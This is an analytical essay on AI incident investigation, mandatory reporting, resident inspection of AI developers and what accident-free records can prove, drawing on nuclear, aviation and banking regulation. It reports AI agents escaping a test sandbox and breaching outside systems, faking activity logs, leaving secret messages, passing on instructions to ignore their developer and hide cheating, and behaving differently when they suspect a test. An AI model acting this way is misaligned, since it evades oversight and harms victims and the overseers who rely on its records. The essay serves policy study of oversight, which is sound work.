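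AI investigators do have one advantage, which is that they can re-run part of an incident. Anthropic could restart its models partway through an attack and see what they did next. The internal research model stopped in the actual incident but continued in most of the re-runs, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Re-runs like these estimate a conditional probability by experiment, whereas the NRC, which cannot repeat the 2020 storm at Duane Arnold, has to rely on a model of the plant. Anthropic also checked which other safeguards would have stopped the attacks. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the filter it uses for autonomous work in its products would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. This check is close to the NRC's practice of asking what else would have had to fail.

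Such experiments cover only the next step or two of a path, but a regulator could use them to rank incidents without agreement on where the path ends. They would have to be repeated for each new model because results can differ between models. In Anthropic's recreation of one attack, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to tell what they would do on a real network.

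## Who learns of an AI incident, and who must tell?

Before anyone can investigate or rank an incident, they have to hear of it. A major nuclear accident is hard to hide, and a large airliner crash is even harder. On the morning of 28 April 1986, a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden set off a radiation alarm because his shoes had picked up fallout from Chernobyl, some 1,100 kilometres away, where a reactor had exploded two days earlier. The Soviet government had told other countries nothing, and it admitted the accident only that evening, after Sweden had begun asking questions.

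An AI incident may leave nothing for outsiders to detect. If an agent bypasses a restriction inside its developer's own network, the only evidence may be a log the developer owns. If it breaks into another organisation's computers, the victim may notice the intrusion without knowing whose agent was responsible.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 the victim, Hugging Face, did notice an attack by AI agents. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, its test of how well agents can attack software, and had switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its public products. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more powerful, unreleased model. They escaped from the test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days without being told to. They were apparently looking for information that would help them pass the test.

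Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July and said that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack. According to Arnold and Llerena's *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), OpenAI revealed on 21 July that the agents were its own. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the public might not have learned whose agents were responsible.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. It has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, so even the company's private records were incomplete.

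California's reporting law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). But at a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the state's emergency services office, which receives the reports, said the breach "did not meet the threshold". Before the bill passed, legislators had limited some of its categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

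Arnold and Llerena thought the law's deception clause might conceivably apply. But to decide, someone would have to know whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting exists to produce that kind of information, so a law should not require a company to have it before reporting.

OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The public learned the details from the company's own account and from outside investigators, who worked within limits OpenAI set.

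Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An office that receives no reports cannot easily find out, because developers may have had no serious incidents, or may have had several and judged each too minor to report.

### How other incidents became public

As a technology company, Hugging Face could recognise what had happened to it. Other incidents reached the public less directly. The table draws on TechRadar, Hoefer and two reports in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper: *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) and an earlier Reuters story. The June date for the Australian case comes from a later court complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), which mentions Australian government websites,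 presumably including the Medicare portal.

| Incident | Who found out, and when | Who made it public, and when |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, January 2026 | Anthropic, in August | Anthropic, on 9 September |
| OpenAI agents hijacked a dormant German-language wiki, spring 2026 | OpenAI, which knew and decided not to disclose it | Reuters, in early September |
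| Google's Gemini breached three companies, May 2026 | Not stated | Google confirmed it in September |
| OpenAI agents reached Australia's Medicare portal, June 2026 | Not stated; OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach | Among the developers' disclosures by October |
| A Claude model sent a false tip to Philadelphia police, 18 July 2026 | Anthropic, in late September | Anthropic, in October |
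| OpenAI agents intruded into RubyGems, a library of software packages, 2026 | Outside parties | Outside parties, before OpenAI acknowledged it |

TechRadar does not say who first noticed the Google or Medicare breaches, which matters for judging the companies. Four months is a long time to keep a known breach quiet, but it may be a reasonable time to discover and confirm one.

The victim of a breach also loses evidence when the warning comes late. According to a TechRadar article, organisations typically keep security logs for 90 days. Under such a policy, logs from the day of the breach would have been deleted six days after OpenAI notified Australia. A company that Gemini breached in May might have had no logs of the breach left by September.

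The German wiki case is the clearest example of deliberate silence. OpenAI later said that the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. This explanation has some merit, since the site was dormant. But OpenAI was judging its own agents, and nobody outside the company could question its judgement until Reuters found the story.

OpenAI then wrote criteria for disclosing unauthorised behaviour that falls short of a breach, and published them on 16 September with six reports, the oldest about a case from October 2025. In one, an unreleased model passed along instructions to ignore OpenAI and to hide cheating. Events like this have no outside victim, so the public would probably never have heard of them without these reports. OpenAI cautioned that the six reports were not a full account of what it knew and did not show how common such behaviour is.

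### GovAI's criticism

GovAI's brief, which Zaheed Kara wrote and the organisation published on 18 September, starts from the way these cases came out. The public had learned of them from independent researchers, AI companies, breached companies and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting, so GovAI concluded that the rules had important gaps. Even the EU, which did receive a notice about Hugging Face, does not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. The brief recommends that policymakers:

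1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. try out safe harbours, meaning legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
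7. require developers to plan repairs, check that they make them, and ensure that the whole industry learns the lessons.

Under the wider reporting duty, OpenAI could not have kept the wiki to itself on the grounds that it was not a security breach. Better attribution might have shortened the five days in which the public did not know whose agents had attacked Hugging Face. Rules on preserving data would help later investigators, but the rules would need to cover records that an agent cannot alter.

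According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The amendment would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face breach, but not a near miss that stayed inside the developer's company.

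Reporting near misses could produce too many reports to read. The NRC, for example, would gain little from receiving every condition report that Callaway's staff file. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise less urgent events in periodic reports. For urgent events, a developer could send a short notice first and a full report once it had the problem under control. That seems workable, though a developer's summary may leave out details that would have alarmed an outsider.

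### Why a company might stay silent

Hoefer points out that a candid report records what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it. Other developers need this information to prevent the next incident, and plaintiffs and prosecutors need it to win cases.

OpenAI's experience since July illustrates the risk. Fifteen state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records and to stop all tests of the kind that led to the breach until it showed that it could run them safely (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California sued on 16 November. According to the complaint, as reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, used the figure against the company, calling the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes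 UK notes that these are cases OpenAI counted itself, not 80 confirmed attacks.

A cautious lawyer might conclude that a company should avoid counting incidents, but the suit also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and commissioned an independent one, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major developer has found. No court has ruled on the claims.

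Searching for incidents carries a similar penalty. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions after the Hugging Face breach, found three break-ins by its own models, and received worldwide publicity for them. A developer that had not looked would have had nothing to announce. Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary reporting exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than uncooperative ones. They add that a company has a reason to do a poor risk assessment if it must report only what the assessment finds and the law sets no minimum for the assessment.

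Competition gives companies another reason not to report incidents. A report may contain trade secrets or show rivals what a new model can do. Anthropic redacted METR's report for a similar reason. Customers may also prefer a supplier that has admitted to fewer accidents, even if it has had no fewer.

A public share offering gives an AI developer reasons both to hide incidents and to disclose them. Anthropic filed for one in late October, an awkward time to admit mistakes, weeks after disclosing the visa applications and the false police tip. But US securities law makes a company liable if its prospectus omits facts that are material to investors, so hiding a serious breach would be risky. That liability may not cover a near miss, which might teach other developers a great deal without affecting the value of the shares.

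Companies have nevertheless disclosed many incidents without a clear legal duty. They may have done so partly out of conscience and partly because a victim or a journalist was likely to reveal the incident anyway. That second motive is weakest for incidents that stay inside the company.

### Aviation's answer

Aviation had a similar problem with mistakes that only the crew knew about. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

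The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has technical expertise but no power to punish pilots, took over the reports. The FAA still pays for most of the scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

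A reporter gives a name and telephone number on a detachable strip so that NASA's analysts can call with questions. The analysts then return the strip as proof of filing, remove details that could identify the reporter, and add some reports to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or others who can correct it.

The reporter gets two kinds of protection. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the report as evidence for a penalty, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake in some other way, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. To qualify, the pilot must have:

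- made the mistake inadvertently, and in a way that does not suggest incompetence;
- filed the report within ten days of the event or of becoming aware of it;
- had no FAA violation in the previous five years.

ASRS reports cannot show how often anything happens, because people choose whether to report and have more reason to do so when they think the FAA may have noticed their mistake. A rise in reports may therefore mean more mistakes or more willingness to admit them. NASA also cannot verify most reports, and once it has removed a reporter's identity, it cannot ask that person more questions.

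These limits matter more for some uses of incident reports than for others. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists several uses, including revealing new risks and helping insurers estimate the cost of known ones. A single ASRS report can reveal a new risk, as United's near miss could have, but insurers could not reliably estimate the cost of a known risk even from a million ASRS reports.

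### Would it work for a few rival companies?

Anonymity would be much harder to preserve for AI than for aviation. The United States has hundreds of thousands of licensed pilots, so a report that an unnamed crew descended too early does little to identify them. Only a few companies train frontier models. If a report said that an agent had sent a false tip to a city's police force, the police could probably work out which developer was responsible, and its rivals might guess. Removing enough detail to prevent this could also remove the lesson. California will face a version of this problem from 2027, when its emergency services office starts publishing yearly summaries of incident reports in anonymised, combined form.

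An engineer reporting an AI incident would also have different motives from a pilot reporting their own mistake. The pilot gains protection for their licence, whereas an engineer who reports an alarming log to an outside body has no licence to protect and may harm their employer without gaining anything. SB 53 protects employees who report certain dangers, but legislators removed contractors from that protection before the bill passed.

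If companies filed the reports, they would need a stronger promise. The FAA could make ASRS work by giving up some of its own power to penalise pilots, because pilots feared the FAA most. No single agency can make the same promise to OpenAI, which has to consider 50 state attorneys general and private lawsuits. Congress could create a broader safe harbour, of the kind that GovAI wants to try out and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes.

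Even a generous safe harbour probably should not cover an event like the Hugging Face breach. ASRS gives no protection for accidents, which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates separately. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends a similar division for AI. It proposes combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public, with an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. Confidential reports would then mainly cover the events that now stay in developers' logs.

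There is some evidence that rivals would learn from one another. Anthropic searched its test records because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it found break-ins it had missed. It needed to know what had happened but not which company was involved, so a confidential warning might have worked just as well.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have agreed to share information about flaws, threats and worrying capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is unclear how they use the agreement, and its three categories do not specifically mention a model acting without instructions. American nuclear companies have shared their operating experience since the Three Mile Island accident, but for many years most of them sold electricity in separate territories, so they had less to lose by helping one another.

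### What became of the White House process

The US government began designing its own reporting process in October. After the visa applications came to light, the Trump administration's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of working out how. The task force's chairman, Jay Clayton, called this a central priority and said mandatory reporting was under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

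The government relied on voluntary guidance for the time being. The document that defined control incidents asks developers to share information about these incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. NIST is a plausible counterpart to NASA because it is not a regulator. But voluntary guidance cannot protect a company from a lawsuit over what it reports.

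The task force took up that problem on 12 November, though accounts of the meeting differ. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) cites an unnamed official who said agencies should limit regulatory liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report critical incidents. That would be a change from October, when the task force threatened developers with unspecified consequences for failing to report.

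By contrast, CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the legal relief as being for critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, that disclose attacks on them. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* also describes it as relief for breached companies. If both accounts are right, the proposal would help a bank admit that an agent had broken into its systems, but it would not help the developer that found the break-in in its own logs.

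Michael also reported progress in November on national standards for developers' reports. On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, but the commitments listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) do not include a procedure for reporting incidents. According to Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı*, the task force has 120 days from 15 October to deliver its report, so the deadline is 12 February 2027.

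## Can inspectors keep up with AI developers?

A reporting rule relies on the developer to notice an incident and decide whether it must be reported. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also relies on reports from plant owners, but it can check them because its own inspectors work inside the plants. Doing the same for AI would require inspectors who have access to a developer's systems and can understand them before the developer replaces them.

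### What a resident inspector knows

American reactor inspectors used to travel from five regional offices and spend about a quarter of their time at the plants, according to *Is It Working*, LegiStorm's copy of an old report by Congress's auditors. In June 1974 regulators began a two-year trial in which two inspectors moved to where they could cover four reactor sites between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the idea after a study in 1977 and began assigning resident inspectors to 20 sites.

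According to the NRC, each plant had at least two resident inspectors by December 2022. About 150 worked across all sites, including some fuel factories and construction sites. They visit control rooms, read the operators' logs, watch tests and repairs, and ask employees whether anything worries them, sometimes working at night or at weekends. According to an older NRC page, *Reactor Inspection Basics*, specialists from the regional offices may carry out another 10 to 25 routine inspections at each plant every year.

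The federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires the owner to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access" equivalent to that of regular employees, once they have identified themselves and complied with the security and radiation rules. The owner must also provide an office, for which the suggested size is 250 square feet.

Resident inspectors qualify by passing an examination before a board of at least three people, and take a refresher course every three years on the type of reactor they inspect. To stay independent, they must disclose earlier relationships with plant staff, avoid most social events staff attend, and leave the plant after seven years at most.

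The programme has had weaknesses. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a trainee who knew pressurised water reactors well enough to teach the course but was going to work on boiling water reactors, the other main American type. Another trainee did very well in the boiling water reactor course, and the agency promptly sent them to a pressurised water reactor. The NRC's inspector general also found that resident inspectors needed better technical support.

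Such mismatches can be corrected because what a resident inspector learns about a plant stays useful for years. Callaway's inspectors could recognise an unusual leakage reading because the same pipes had leaked at much the same rate for a long time. The NRC also judges each plant's performance against established thresholds, and a resident can see whether this year's figures are drifting towards one.

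Seven years is a sensible limit at a plant like that. An inspector finishing a seven-year posting at an AI developer in December 2026 would have started before OpenAI released GPT-3, and would have spent her first years learning about models that the company has long since retired. She would still have learned which managers took warnings seriously and which records were unreliable. This knowledge stays useful longer than knowledge of a model, and it is probably the best argument for stationing inspectors at a company.

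### Who may inspect an AI developer

The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models for the British government, but it depends on developers to give it access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute before launching it on 1 September 2026, though it did give the model to similar American organisations. This was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

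Anthropic had not explained the decision when ITPro published its article. British officials suspected a wider protectionist shift among American companies. Another possible, more ordinary explanation is that the US government had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and a sister model in June, which essentially barred foreign users from both. The institute had also written about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, though ITPro does not link this to the decision. The institute could do nothing about the decision. OpenAI let it test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, so the British government's knowledge of each model depended on which company had made it.

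The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, which is not a regulator. The center too tests models by agreement with their developers.

The European Union has given itself more power. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can demand documents about a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The act set August 2026 as the start date for these powers, so they are too new to have much of a record. As written, they are the closest AI equivalent to the NRC's right of entry, but they are narrower because the right to evaluate a model does not include a right to walk around the company while it builds the next one.

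The deepest access so far has gone to a private body, METR, and depends on a contract. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls it "employee-like access". CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Withholding the architecture would be strange at a nuclear plant, where inspectors start from the design.

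Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge publicly. Other reviewers have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. CNA also notes that the developers choose their own reviewers, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic became more flexible during the negotiations.

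Jacob Krell, a director at a cybersecurity company, says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects a team that small to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the lab's internal documents, and he would judge the access scheme by whether its headcount grows as the models become more capable. Two resident inspectors can cover a nuclear plant, but unlike inspectors at an AI lab, they don't have to design new tests while they read the logs.

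### Reviews that arrive after the next model

Outside reviewers have nevertheless found things the public could not have learned otherwise. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. After seeing non-public material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

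METR had much better access when it examined the next such report, from August: a private version, about 11 weeks of internal data, and interviews with employees. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also thought the public version understated how much Anthropic's progress was accelerating. Inspectors could not have made that comparison without access to the company.

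But METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it applied to. If the time horizon of the best models doubles every 89 to 196 days, it grows by a factor of 1.5 to 2.4 in that time. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training one unreleased model in July, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. A warning that arrives two models late may still help people judge how candid the company was, but it can't prompt precautions for the models it concerns.

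Incident investigations have been quicker but narrower. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied how roughly 700 OpenAI agents behaved in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI set the limits of the investigation. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) about six weeks after Hugging Face announced the breach.

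METR's agreement to investigate the four break-ins by Claude models is broader. Anthropic promised METR access to test records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who would be allowed to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended on 4 November. METR published reports the next day about the acceleration of Anthropic's research, but The Indian Express describes that work as separate from the hacking inquiry.

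Preparing for that inquiry led Anthropic to find the fourth break-in, which was by then seven months old. Anthropic had delegated the first search of its records to AI agents, and they missed a set of tests that had been connected to the internet. Staff noticed the gap in August while collecting records to hand over to METR. Knowing that an outsider will inspect their files can make people check them more carefully, and this benefit doesn't depend on how quickly the outsider works.

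In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading "within days or weeks". They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as expired when an assumption fails. They also propose four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first, and they think the top two are not yet feasible. Only at the highest level could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Several contributors work for organisations that already assess AI models, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits, but their estimate of what auditors can do today is low.

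Legislators have set a slower timetable, with Illinois requiring annual audits from 2028. If the published doubling times hold, the best models' time horizon will grow between four and 22 times from December 2026 to the start of that year. California's approach includes a registry of auditors, which may help a company or an agency find competent people, but registered auditors still need a right of access to what they audit. *Trust but Verify*, by Ziosi, Singer and colleagues, defends the thinking behind California's SB 53, which trusts developers to design their own precautions and relies on government bodies to check the results. The paper accepts that the state will have to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

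An annual audit can still be useful for matters that do not change with each new model, such as whether a company's leaders overrule its safety staff. But an auditor who tried to certify the models themselves once a year would mostly be assessing models that newer ones had already replaced.

### When the model notices the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Nuclear inspectors have never had to worry about this when checking a pump. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect an emissions test, but a language model can develop a similar ability without anyone intending it, because it has learned from a vast amount of text what contrived situations look like.

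In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported an early measurement of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The rate rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent over one experimental training run. In related experiments, models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. An inspector who relied on such a test would therefore have judged the model too favourably.

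Newer models more often voice suspicion that they are being tested. In a set of tests called Siren, Anthropic gave six Claude models routine maintenance tasks inside deliberately flawed sandboxes, and left passwords and files outside that would help them finish. Some tasks were impossible without leaving the sandbox. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* reports that the four most recent models mentioned in their reasoning that this might be a test in 43 to 67 per cent of scenarios, compared with 29 and 36 per cent for the two older ones. The newer models misused what they found outside in 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of scenarios, compared with 25.8 per cent for Mythos 5. Anthropic's researchers do not know whether the newer models' caution came from suspicion or from training.

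These figures allow a rough check. If a model voices suspicion in a share s of scenarios, then

overall rate of misuse = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

If the newer models misused things only in scenarios where they voiced no suspicion, their misuse rate in those scenarios would be about 5 per cent. This uses the least favourable figures, 1.6 per cent misuse and 67 per cent suspicion, and divides 1.6 by 0.33. The result is still far below Mythos 5's rate of 25.8 per cent across all scenarios. Voiced suspicion therefore cannot explain the whole improvement, and some of it is probably due to training. The calculation does not account for unvoiced suspicion, which is more worrying.

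Anthropic and the UK institute have had a similar disagreement. During one of the institute's evaluations, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or because they detected that they were being evaluated. Inspectors at a nuclear plant might disagree about what a leak test means for safety, but not about whether the valve worked better because it was being tested.

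Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. While attacking real systems, Mythos 5 and Anthropic's internal research model both wrote that the internet was simulated, and if they believed it, they had less reason to hold back. So an inspector who learns that a model often suspects it is being tested can't assume that it will behave worse in real use than in tests. It could behave better, and which way it differs may depend on whether the test rewards restraint or asks for an attack.

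Questioning the model directly has the same weakness. When Anthropic later asked Mythos 5 about its attack, the model was more likely to admit that it might have caused harm if it was told no outside observer would see the answer. A human employee might well do the same, which is why NRC inspectors check what plant staff tell them against the equipment.

More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they can be dangerous. A fully isolated test is safe, but the model may easily recognise it because websites fail to load and companies don't exist. Connecting the test to the real internet makes it more convincing, but the model may then send malicious code to a real software developer. Reactor tests can be dangerous too, and the Chernobyl explosion happened during a safety test. Inspectors could reduce the danger by replaying records of genuine work up to a chosen point and then letting the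 model continue in an isolated copy of the work environment, though the copy would have to be realistic enough to fool the model.

People can also be too quick to blame evaluation awareness when a test fails to give warning. Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal that Mythos 5 was capable of misbehaving this badly. The company says it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. Any inspectorate can have a gap like this in its tests, and Anthropic has since added such an exercise.

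### Can inspectors catch up?

People who think these institutions can transfer to AI can answer that very few companies need inspecting. With 150 inspectors, as many as the NRC has resident at its sites, five frontier developers could have 30 each. That would be a small expense for an industry in which one company, Anthropic, was preparing what KSL says could be the biggest share offering ever. The small number of firms is therefore an advantage for AI inspection, and it suggests that having only six people is a choice rather than a necessity.

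Finding the 150 would be harder. The NRC recruits from the US Navy's reactor programme, the nuclear industry and universities. In AI, much of the relevant experience is inside the companies that inspectors would have to watch, and those companies also hire people who work on oversight. According to the notes in Ziosi and colleagues' report, one contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since moved to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and another to the California office that receives incident reports. Moves like these spread knowledge in both directions, but they give reviewers a reason not to offend a future employer. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods. The FAA coped with scarce expertise by letting Boeing's employees approve much of Boeing's work, but this did not prevent the 737 MAX's safety failures.

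Because there are few AI developers, evaluators also depend more on the goodwill of each one. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, but it accepts free use of their models for its evaluations and research. If one developer withdrew its cooperation, METR would lose insight into a large part of frontier AI. NRC inspectors, by contrast, keep their access to a plant even when they have angered its owner.

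Inspectors can use AI too. Anthropic widened its search for break-ins to about 481 million test records, used a first scan to pick out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and had Claude review those. At ten minutes a record, one person would need more than 750 years of full-time work to read them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious or worse. No human inspectorate could have covered that many records. AI inspectors might eventually provide better coverage than nuclear inspectors, who can only sample what happens at a plant.

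The weakness is that Claude was used to check Claude's behavior. One of Anthropic's automated monitors had accepted Mythos 5's claim that its attack was simulated, and the earlier agent-led search had missed a whole set of tests. To make the result more credible, an inspector could either use a rival company's model or plant a few known incidents among the records and count how many the reviewing model finds.

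Developers also have better tools than inspectors. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. People are poor judges of their own productivity, and the true figure may be much lower. But if the advantage is at all large, inspectors who can use only public models will fall further behind as internal ones improve. Any right of access would have to let inspectors use the developer's newest model in their work, as well as study it.

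Banking is a better precedent than nuclear power for inspecting firms that are richer and move faster than their inspectors. Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, who rotate between posts and can draw on decades of past examinations. Banks constantly invent new products and pay far more than their supervisors do, yet few people conclude that supervision is pointless. But supervisors sometimes fail to keep up with a growing bank, even with legal powers and permanent access. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after growing very quickly, the Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find.

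Bank examiners have some experience with subjects that behave differently under inspection. Some banks have cut their borrowing just before reporting dates to look safer than they usually were. Supervisors can respond by asking for daily averages, which are much harder to manipulate. Inspectors could similarly judge an AI model by records of its ordinary work rather than by its behavior in an examination. They would need those records to be complete, but OpenAI's agents had faked parts of theirs.

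## How much can a record without accidents prove?

Suppose an AI developer's records were complete and no failure went unnoticed. In practice some incidents do go unnoticed, but this assumption helps show the most that a clean record could prove.

### The rule of three

If a system fails with probability p on each task, and the tasks are independent, the chance that it completes n tasks without failing is

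(1 − p)^n

The larger p is, the more surprising a clean record would be. An assessor can therefore look for the value of p at which a record this clean would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If no failures occur in n trials, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this calculation to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths from keyhole operations. A surgeon who has operated on 100 patients without a death could still have a death rate of 3 per cent.

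*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing the clean record. This does not mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the system is better than the bound, because that probability also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand.

The approximation works for n above about 30. For shorter records the exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). If each year since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022 counts as one trial, and the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe has not changed, four years without a catastrophe rule out only a yearly chance above 53 per cent. A single year without one rules out only a chance above 95 per cent. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is that high, but they must base that view on something other than the number of quiet years.

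Greater confidence requires a longer record. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6. According to Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, if software handles 4,602 demands without failing, we can be 99 per cent confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands. (The formula above uses a slightly different statistical method and gives 4,603.) This holds only if the tests resemble real use and whoever checks the results recognises every failure.

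A target of one failure in 1,000 demands is modest enough to test, and British regulators once relied on it. In the early 1990s they were licensing the Sizewell B reactor, which has software that shuts it down in an emergency. The original requirement was no more than one failure in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that one in 1,000 would be enough because Sizewell also had a simpler backup system without software. The regulators accepted that the software met this target because of how its developers had built and analysed it, and extensive realistic testing later supported the figure. Testing for the original target would have taken about 46,000 tests without a failure.

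### A billion hours

Aviation's target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is far beyond this kind of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, imagined an assessor who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate. If the program then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

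t₀ / (t₀ + t)

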